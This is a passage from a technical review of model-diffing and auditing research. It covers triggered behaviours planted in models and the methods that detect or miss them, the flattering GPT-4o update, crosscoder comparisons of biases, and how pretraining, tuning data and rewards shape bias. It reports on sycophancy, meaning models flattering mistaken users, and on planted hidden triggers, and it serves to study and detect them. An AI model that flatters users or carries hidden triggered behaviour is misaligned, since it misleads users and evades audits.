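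Training can also remove a trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted behaviours that a trigger switches on, and penalized the model for departing from its base when the trigger was absent. The planted behaviour then dropped far down the token lists of both ADL and Diff Mining. The KL term in RLHF is a related penalty, but it applies to the model's answers to training prompts, not to web text. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections from comparisons with the base also appeared in the controls, so they did not show a planted behaviour. Kocher and colleagues had no such control for the 52 beliefs.

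### Biases that nobody planted

Some evidence comes from less artificial training. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model that had learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". Nobody had planted the increased use of "Hmm", but it is easy to notice by reading a few of the model's answers.

Goodfire came closer to measuring the effect of an ordinary reward by studying OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Before this training, the model refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all of 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied about once in 100. When the training was 5% complete, ordinary sampling still produced only refusals, but the amplified model, with α = 20, complied once in 25 attempts. Amplification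 therefore revealed a side effect of the reward well before it appeared in ordinary samples.

This result comes from one prompt, and several of the answers counted as harmful were mild, such as hoping the parents would forget the birthday. Goodfire also didn't do a comparison run with random rewards. With α as high as 20, almost any small change to the model's weights might have weakened its refusals, so the result doesn't establish that this reward was responsible.

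A better test would use a reward whose side effect researchers can predict from the covariance rule, such as a reward model that favours agreement with mistaken users. They could tune one copy of a model on that reward and another on the same scores shuffled among the answers, then check whether they can tell the two apart with Diff Mining. Ordinary web text would probably work poorly, because sycophancy has no subject word like "chocolate" and web text rarely contains a user waiting for a reply. Researchers would have to run the models on conversations in which someone has just said something false, and the raised tokens might then include "Yes" and "right". But an auditor who chose those conversations would already suspect sycophancy.

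## Searching released models for differences nobody named

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company had tested the update before release, but none of its tests measured sycophancy. Several groups have since built methods that compare two models without a list of attributes to check.

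### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a more detailed account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, new uses of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

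The covariance rule shows how this could happen. If the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals, then for gentle tuning

Δ(a) ≈ β × [w₁ × Cov(a, r₁) + w₂ × Cov(a, r₂)]

Suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 lower than correcting ones, and user ratings score them 0.5 higher. With the main signal alone, ideal tuning at β = 10 would reduce a model's rate of agreeing with mistaken users from 30% to 2%. Changing only the weights, to one half for each signal, gives a combined gap of 0.1 in favour of agreement, and the same tuning would raise the rate from 30% to 54%.

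Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, including tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. It also gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and use of the product. The results looked good, but the update had been trained partly on the same sort of ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence of quality. A molecule's score is weak evidence for the same reason when it comes from the predictor that guided the generator.

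Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it. The testers had noticed something they had no name for, and they had no measurement to support their concerns.

### Describing differences between paired answers

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding such differences from outputs alone. Unlike Diff Mining, these methods don't need the models' logits, so outsiders can use them on commercial products. Both start with one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

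In the first method, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. The researchers replace the names of the two models being compared with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same topic, and a clustering program groups similar descriptions. Gemini then summarizes each group as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The researchers assign the hypothesis to the model named in most of the group's descriptions, and drop the group if fewer than 65% of them name that model.

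The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, as Beigi and colleagues did to look for reward hacking. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every answer together with its prompt, and the autoencoder records which interpretable features are active. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" The researchers then rank the features by how much more often one model's answers activate them than the other's. Gemini labels the top features and turns them into 40 hypotheses.

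To test the hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues collected answers to another 500 prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge model decided which one fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. It didn't know which model had written which answer. Two of the study's five metrics come from these verdicts:

frequency = pairs where the judge picked an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it picked the predicted model / pairs where it picked an answer

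Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). For a yes-or-no attribute, this score equals Δ, since pairs in which both answers have the attribute cancel out. Kempf and colleagues object that rare, consistent differences can get the same score as common, weak ones, a distinction they consider important. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always in the predicted model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair and points to the predicted model only 55% of the time.

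The other three metrics are the acceptance rate and two ratings. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the original answers. Three language models give the ratings, from 1 to 5, for how interesting a hypothesis would be if true and how abstract it is. A hypothesis about punctuation gets a low abstraction score, and one about reasoning style gets a high one.

The team tried both methods on a Qwen model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a newer preview. These are some of the hypotheses, with the combined score added:

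| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0 points |
| Tuned Qwen states false or invented information | 39.1% | 71.3% | 16.7 points |
| Tuned Qwen gives harmful or unethical advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 points |
| Gemini preview uses headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 35.0 points |
| Gemini preview uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 10.6 points |

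Harmful advice, the behaviour the earlier researchers had trained, has the lowest combined score of the five. It appeared in only 17 of the 500 pairs, but the judge attributed it to the tuned model all 17 times, which would happen about once in 131,000 attempts if the judge were guessing at random. Other hypotheses have weaker evidence. The autoencoder method also produced the hypothesis that the tuned Qwen promotes aggressive growth strategies, and the judge attributed this to the tuned model in 14 of 17 pairs. Random guessing would give at least 14 with a probability of 0.6%, which would not pass a Bonferroni correction for 40 hypotheses.

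Counts confirmed some of the findings. Qwen's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68, and the share of Gemini answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The language-model method gave more abstract hypotheses, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3 against 2.4 to 3.5. For example, its hypothesis about the Gemini preview was that the model organizes information in tables, while the autoencoder method's was that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. The judge also usually accepted more of the language-model method's hypotheses. In the dissertation *So What's the Vibe?*, which includes earlier versions of both approaches, Dunlap (2026) had found larger differences with autoencoders than with a language-model baseline. Kempf and colleagues improved that kind of baseline, which may be why the autoencoders'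 advantage largely disappeared.

The interest ratings are less reliable. The raters gave 2.67 to the plain statement that the tuned Qwen gives harmful advice, but 4.33 to the autoencoder method's wordier version of much the same finding. The raters also had instructions to mark down purely stylistic differences unless these clearly mattered, so an auditor who sorted by this rating might have put "more enthusiastic tone" near the bottom of the list for the GPT-4o update.

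A fixed set of prompts also limits what either method can find. If a model misbehaves in one answer in 2,000, there is only a 39% chance of seeing it even once in 1,000 answers, and a single example won't form a group.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to search for differences between models. Their diffing agent can send any prompt to both models and get up to five answers from each. It uses the answers to choose its next prompt, for up to ten turns. It then reports one difference and the conditions under which it occurs, or reports that it found none. The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, starting from a different prompt each time, such as a request for a haiku or a question about boiling eggs.

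With only five answers per model, identical models can easily look different. Suppose two identical models each mention the weather in half of their answers on average. The chance that one mentions it in all five answers and the other in none is about 1 in 500. But an agent that looks at a hundred independent attributes like this has an 18% chance of seeing at least one such split. The instructions therefore tell the agent to assume that the models are the same, to test any pattern on new prompts, and to look for cases where it fails.

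To test this, the researchers gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was a false alarm. They describe the false alarm rate as low and expect it to fall further if one agent proposes differences and another checks them. An agent that kept exactly to the 5% error rate in its instructions would still produce two or three false alarms in 50 runs.

They also tested behaviours that appeared only when a trigger was present. One model replied in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words, and another avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. The researchers produced each behaviour by adding a hidden instruction only when the trigger was present, so the model was otherwise unchanged. The agent earned half the marks for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the trigger. In one run it earned full marks for reporting that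 the model answers in French when an English prompt is shorter than about 175 characters.

The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. Some triggers were hard to come across, such as spelling errors, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained.

To test whether comparing two models works better than auditing one alone, the researchers planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. An agent that could question both the original and the altered model almost always scored higher than one that could question only the altered model. This makes sense, because an agent can't tell that answers have become 10% longer without knowing their original length.

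One of the single-model agent's mistakes came when it audited a model with altered indentation. It reported that the model reuses a few names in its stories, calling dogs and cats "Barnaby" and vampires and chefs "Elias". This may well be true, but the unaltered model probably does it too, so the habit would not show up as a difference between the two.

The agent found a similar habit when it compared two released models. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man, often named Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the name and gender. Someone who asks for one story would have no reason to notice. In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. The researchers spot-checked the findings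 and say they held up, but these examples come from a shortlist of the most interesting findings, chosen by another Gemini model.

### A planted trait that both searches missed

Both teams also tested a version of Gemma-2-9b that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to assume that its user is a woman. When asked what to wear to a wedding, for example, the model gives advice for a woman. Neither team's methods found this assumption.

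According to Kempf and colleagues' methods, the tuned model also gives shorter answers, repeats itself and invents more facts. The DeepMind agent reported that the model writes single paragraphs with little formatting and no longer points out that it is an AI when a user asks about something dangerous. These differences appear to be real side effects of the training.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why they had missed the trait. The training had worked, since the model did show the trait on questions like the one about the wedding. But another model rated only 57 of their 1,000 prompts as likely to bring out an assumption about the user's gender. They collected 200 answers from each model to each of these 57 prompts. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result, so any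 output-based method would have had little to find on these prompts. The judge could have missed a small difference, though, because it sometimes treated the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user and sometimes did not.

The DeepMind researchers blame the test model. They suspect that the training used to plant traits slightly damages many models, so that the intended trait is only one of many differences and not the most noticeable. On this view, the agent was right to report the largest real differences, and developers of test models should use such agents to find and remove the side effects.

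This is a fair criticism of the test model, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent missed the trait. Kempf and colleagues could not have found a trait that their prompts did not bring out, but the agent could have asked about wedding clothes. One of its 50 starting prompts even asked the model to make fun of the user's outfit. The design of the search probably contributed, because each run ends with a single finding. If the tuned model's answers are obviously shorter, run after run can report only that difference.

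Real updates also change many things at once. The Gemini preview had more headings and tables than the stable version, and these differences could have hidden a shift toward flattery. Researchers could give each new run a list of the differences already found and ask for others. They could also use a control like that of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which was fine-tuned on similar conversations without the assumption about gender, so that the side effects would mostly cancel.

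### Comparing the internal activity of unrelated models

Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internal activity might have revealed the trait. Most methods that use this activity compare a model with its own base model, because the two share an architecture and their activity can be subtracted directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead compares models from different companies.

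A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that represents two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder learns one set of features for both. Each feature i has an activation fᵢ and two directions, dᵢᴬ in model A's internal activity and dᵢᴮ in model B's. The crosscoder tries to reconstruct both models' activity as

activity of A ≈ sum of fᵢ × dᵢᴬ

activity of B ≈ sum of fᵢ × dᵢᴮ

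A feature whose direction is close to zero in model B matters only in model A. The models also divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9", so a program first matches the corresponding stretches of text.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss features that belong to only one model, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and fixed those features' directions in the other model at zero. In artificial data where they knew which features were exclusive, this version found more of them than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false ones. Because the reserved features are exclusive by construction, even two identical models would each get about 6,550 of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features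 labelled exclusive do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they propose the method as a first screen.

To decide which features to examine, they had Claude describe each one from the texts that activated it most and flag any that might be harmful. The instructions listed categories such as prejudice, censorship and deception, along with any other concerning pattern. Learning the features was therefore open-ended, but choosing among them was less so.

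They then tested the flagged features by steering, which can strengthen or suppress a feature while the model writes. Among the main findings were:

- Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B. The model normally refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square. With the feature strengthened, it produced propaganda, and with the feature suppressed, it gave a more truthful answer.
- American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Strengthening the feature turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority.
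- Refusals on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it removed refusals of requests for song lyrics and book passages, although the model mostly made up the text.

Suppressing a feature reveals more about a model's ordinary behaviour than amplifying it does. When Qwen stops avoiding a subject because a feature has been suppressed, that feature was contributing to the avoidance. Llama gave a balanced answer until the researchers amplified its exceptionalism feature, and suppressing that feature had no interpretable effect. The experiment therefore shows that Llama can be made to boast about America, but not that it usually does so more than Qwen.

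Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked that the features were exclusive. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activity, used it to translate a feature from one model to the other, and steered both models. A judge rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. All the main features scored 5, the maximum.

But a feature can also score 5 because the translation failed. In one of the paper's examples, strengthening a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen's output is poor evidence that the two models treat floating islands differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that the score is a proxy, and that an exclusive feature doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Steering the two political features on 30 prompts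 each gave better evidence, because each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

The results also depend on chance in training the crosscoder. Across three training seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. Failing to find a feature for a bias with a single crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that the bias is absent. A similar Communist Party feature also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but this is only a partial replication, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B's pretrained base.

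Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that this kind of comparison might have caught the GPT-4o update before its release. That is possible, but nobody has tested it, and in their preliminary experiments crosscoders did poorly at comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Checking the GPT-4o update would probably have required that type of comparison, since OpenAI describes its updates as new rounds of post-training. A method that compares paired answers seems better suited to it.

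### Differences without known causes

None of the differences between released models in these studies is yet known to come from a training objective. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining text, architecture, tuning data and whatever rewards their developers used. GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice the size of the model that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared it with. Qwen's avoidance of Tiananmen Square could come from censored text in pretraining, refusals in its tuning examples, or a reward that penalized certain answers, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about which.

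The same is true of Elias Thorne. A reward model might have favoured stories with that sort of hero, and heavy optimization could then have made him common. But he might equally have come from tuning data written by another language model, or from chance in a single training run. Google could narrow down the cause by asking the model for the same stories at each stage of training. If Elias became common only during reinforcement learning, the cause would be in that stage, though it could still be the prompts rather than the reward. Factorial designs can narrow it down further by varying the data and the objective separately.

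The public knows more about GPT-4o's training objective than about those of most products, but OpenAI changed several things in one update and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI could test that explanation by training the update again with the same data and memory changes but without the reward for thumbs-up ratings, repeating both versions with several seeds, and comparing how often they agree with users who are wrong.

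## Separating the effects of pretraining, tuning data and chance

People accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, even if the logic is poor. Psychologists call this belief bias, and language models can have it too. Instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, seemed to create this bias in the open model T5 and the opposite bias in another open model, OLMo. On one test, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

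The two models differed in both pretraining and tuning data, so these scores can't show which difference was responsible. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to find out by tuning each model on the other's data. They also repeated every run to see how much chance contributed.

### Scoring a bias with matched prompts

A bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral control prompt and a treatment prompt, which adds something that tends to bias people. One of the tests is for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard. The control asks a manager how much testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The treatment first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is

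score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (larger of the two answers)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias that people usually show. A model that answers 50% to the control and 70% to the treatment scores 20/70 = 0.29.

Thirty of the 32 tests work this way, with 1,000 test cases each. The other two measure belief bias on logically valid arguments and the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one worth more. Their score is the share of treatment answers that pick a particular option minus the share of control answers that do. T5's score of 0.50 means it picked that option 50 percentage points more often when the question invited the bias.

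### Repeating the tuning

T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant. Itzhak and colleagues first tuned each model on its original tuning data three times, with a different random seed each time. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

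The three runs of a recipe had almost the same accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but some of their biases differed widely:

| Bias | Model and data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Developers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the status quo | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Overweighting negative information | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Favouring one's own group | T5, Flan | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
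| Belief bias, valid arguments | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | T5, Flan | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Someone who had trained only the third OLMo would have reported that this recipe makes a model prefer the status quo, but the other two runs suggest a strong preference for change.

Averaged over the 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.10 for OLMo and 0.13 for T5. That is roughly as large as the average bias (0.11 and 0.09, ignoring signs), though the researchers call the variation moderate. When they averaged the three seeds, they recovered some of the pattern in the developers' models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

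### Swapping the tuning data

The researchers then tuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. They call this cross-tuning. It completes a factorial design, in which every base model meets every dataset. These are the average scores for belief bias on valid arguments:

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

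The sign of the score depends on the base model, and swapping the tuning data hardly changes the score. But this explains only part of the original difference, because the retuned T5 never came close to 0.50, and the retuned models are only 0.30 apart, while the developers' two models were 0.82 apart. Something the retuning left out must account for the rest, perhaps the other 14.65 million Flan examples or the training of all the weights. If it was the missing examples, tuning data would explain much of the original difference.

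To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and tested whether models lie closer together when they share a base or when they share tuning data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when models are about as close to another group as to their own. They calculated the score from the 32 overall bias scores and again from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. The last column shows a separate check on models based on Llama 2 and Mistral.

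| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| A clustering program | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

The base model gives the better grouping in every column, and that grouping is at least as good as the one found by a program that looks for two clusters without labels. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

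That claim is too strong because all these scores are close to zero. The variation in the twelve retuned models' published scores can also be split directly by source. In this experiment, the base model accounts for about 20% of the variation, the tuning data for 13%, and particular combinations of the two for 11%. Chance alone would give each of these about 7%. The remaining 56% is variation between seeds, which reflects chance in tuning.

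Here, "pretraining" covers the differences between T5 and OLMo in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from. There is also only one pretrained copy of each, so judging by the MultiBERTs experiments, some of the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

The check on Llama 2 and Mistral used six models that other groups had tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Because these groups had trained all the weights, LoRA can't explain the result. But all three Mistral models came from one developer, which made none of the Llama models, so grouping by base also groups by developer. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so any given split has a one in ten chance of being the best by luck.

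### Values that reward models inherit

Reward models also start out as pretrained language models, usually instruction-tuned ones, which developers then train to score answers. A tendency from pretraining could therefore enter the objective itself. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, Google's family of open models, favour different values.

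Their method, exhaustive token search, starts with a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer, so the researchers don't have to guess which answers to try. They then sort the tokens by score. In earlier work, they used this method on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

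The new study tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about agency (individual goals, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "family"). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

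Gemma's and Llama's reward models differ in emphasis, but both gave high scores to communion words. On average, Gemma's ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues examined the language models that the reward models were built on. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words. The pattern appeared in the raw pretrained versions as well as the instruction-tuned ones, which is good evidence that the difference predates both instruction tuning and reward training.

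They also searched for the words that best separate the two language models. The log-ratio of two models' probabilities acts as an implicit reward, but it is a poor guide to single words because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 0.1 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama. Its log-ratio is 1.61 and its weighted score 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ has a much larger log-ratio, 9.2, but a weighted score of almost zero.

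To test this mixture-weighted log-ratio, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, using prompts in the fine-tuning format, those ten words scored highest. When they compared Gemma with Llama on the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens (0.50), and "Love" had the second lowest (−0.39), just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pairings are not fully independent, because they reuse the same ten models and one question, but they show that the result is not specific to one pair.

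### Holding the preference data fixed

The public reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and used the same preference pairs and training settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

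When reward models built on Llama and Gemma were trained on the Skywork dataset, the gap in how they ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then stopped narrowing. The choice of dataset made little difference to the final gap, but the amount of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. A reward model built on Qwen leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two when trained on the largest dataset.

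Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

Each combination of base model and data was run only once, with a fixed seed, so the experiment can't measure the effect of chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between Llama and Gemma, because the gap appears so consistently in other developers' models. The figure of 100,000 comparisons is much less certain, because it depends on a few single runs.

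These results complicate the idea of an objective-induced bias. If developers tune a language model with a Gemma-based reward model and the language model starts to favour communion, the reward caused the shift, but the preference may have come from Gemma's pretraining rather than from the raters. Christian and colleagues did not tune any language models with their reward models, so it is unknown how much of the gap would carry over.

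### When the reward varies too

In both studies, part of a tuned model's bias was present before tuning. But Itzhak and colleagues varied the examples a model imitates, and Christian and colleagues varied the reward model's base and training data. Neither team tuned one base model with different rewards, so neither showed that objectives matter little.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating these effects. The researchers tuned two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on two preference datasets with two training methods (DPO and PPO), running all eight combinations. The tuned models then chose what to tell someone about, for example, a cake that deserved one star. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and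 to being kind.

Training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, made both base models more informative than training on HH-RLHF, in which people rated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama whichever dataset it was trained on, so the choice of base model still affected the results after tuning.

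This is still weak evidence about rewards. All four PPO runs used the same reward model, so only the DPO runs varied the preferences the model learned to satisfy. Even in those runs, each dataset also supplied the examples for an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning. Each combination had one run, and the error bars show variation between wordings of the test, not between training seeds.

The clearest case of a reward whose effect depends on the base model is in *Spurious Rewards*, where Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on mathematics with rewards that ranged from useful to meaningless. On the MATH-500 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 when they rewarded wrong ones, and 21.4 when they assigned rewards at random. OLMo and Llama models gained little from the wrong or random rewards, and sometimes got worse. How much the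 reward appears to matter therefore depends on the model tested, from hardly at all in Qwen to decisively in OLMo.

The random reward also changed how Qwen wrote. Qwen reasoned in Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards. A random reward has no covariance with any attribute, so the formula for ideal tuning predicts no change. The shift must come from the way real training departs from that ideal. Shao and colleagues say the cause is clipping, a limit on how far each update can move the model, which they argue can reinforce habits the model already has.

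*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to test questions in Qwen's pretraining data.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The review lists a third explanation, that stronger models benefit more, and leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

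*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model more strictly. Its researchers gave two checkpoints of OLMo 2 stored answers and random rewards in 16 paired runs, with both identical within each pair. The outcomes still differed, so the cause must lie in the checkpoints.

### Several bases, several rewards, several seeds

To find out how much a reward contributes to a bias, researchers could tune several base models with each of several rewards, and repeat every combination with several seeds. The prompts and the number of updates would stay the same throughout. Here is an invented result for two bases and two rewards, where each number is the share of answers that agree with a mistaken user, averaged over three seeds:

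| Base model | Accuracy reward | Approval reward | Effect of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| B | 30% | 60% | +30 points |

The effect of the approval reward depends on the base model, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction here is the difference between the two effects, 30 − 4 = 26 points. The average effect, 17 points, is far from the effect on either base. A team that had only base A would report that the approval reward is nearly harmless. If a team had both bases but only the accuracy reward, it would see a 20-point difference between the bases and learn nothing about the effect of the approval reward.

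Whether the 26-point interaction could be chance depends on the number of seeds and how much results vary between them. If each combination is run with n seeds and the standard deviation across those runs is s, the standard error of the interaction is 2s/√n. With three seeds and an s of 4 points, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the interaction is clear. If s is 15 points instead, the standard error is 17 points, and the interaction could easily be chance.

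The cross-tuning data contain an example of the second kind. Information bias is the habit of seeking information that can't affect a decision. Tuning on Flan instead of Tulu-2 raised it by 0.41 in T5 and lowered it by 0.10 in OLMo, an apparent interaction of 0.51. But T5's three scores on Tulu-2 were −0.38, 0.38 and 0.13, and the interaction's standard error is about 0.27. At 1.9 standard errors, this is weak evidence of a real interaction, especially since it is one of the two largest interactions among 32 biases.

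An interaction can also come from the choice of scale. Under ideal tuning, a given reward gap multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in every base. In the invented table, approval multiplies base B's odds by 3.5, from 0.43 to 1.5. The same factor would raise base A from 10% to 28%, which is 18 points compared with B's 30, even though the effect on the odds is identical. Researchers should therefore compare odds as well as percentages. In the table, base A reaches only 14%, well below 28%, so this interaction would remain on either scale.

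The researchers should also test a random reward, since the results with Qwen show that training can change a model even when the reward carries no information. They should give the other rewards a similar spread, so that all of them affect training equally strongly. If the rewards come from reward models, the researchers should use each set of preferences to train reward models on more than one base model. Otherwise, values that a reward model inherits from its base will look like the raters' preferences.

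Testing every combination of three bases, three rewards and five seeds would take 45 runs. These would need 45 to 90 processor-hours, excluding reward-model training, if each run took one or two hours, as it did for El and Zou's small models.

Even then, how much the base model and the reward each seem to matter would depend on which ones the researchers compared. The choice between two similar rewards will seem to matter less than the choice between two very different base models. A company deciding between two particular rewards should therefore test those two on the base model it plans to use.

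## Preferences carried in number sequences

Two generators can differ in ways that nobody can recognize by reading their outputs, unlike the attributes compared so far, such as agreement, hostility or a hero named Elias. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists, and the copy began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

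Researchers call the model with the preference the "teacher" and the copy the "student". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which Cloud and colleagues tuned through OpenAI's service, but less consistent in open models such as Qwen2.5-7B.

### From a prompt to a preference

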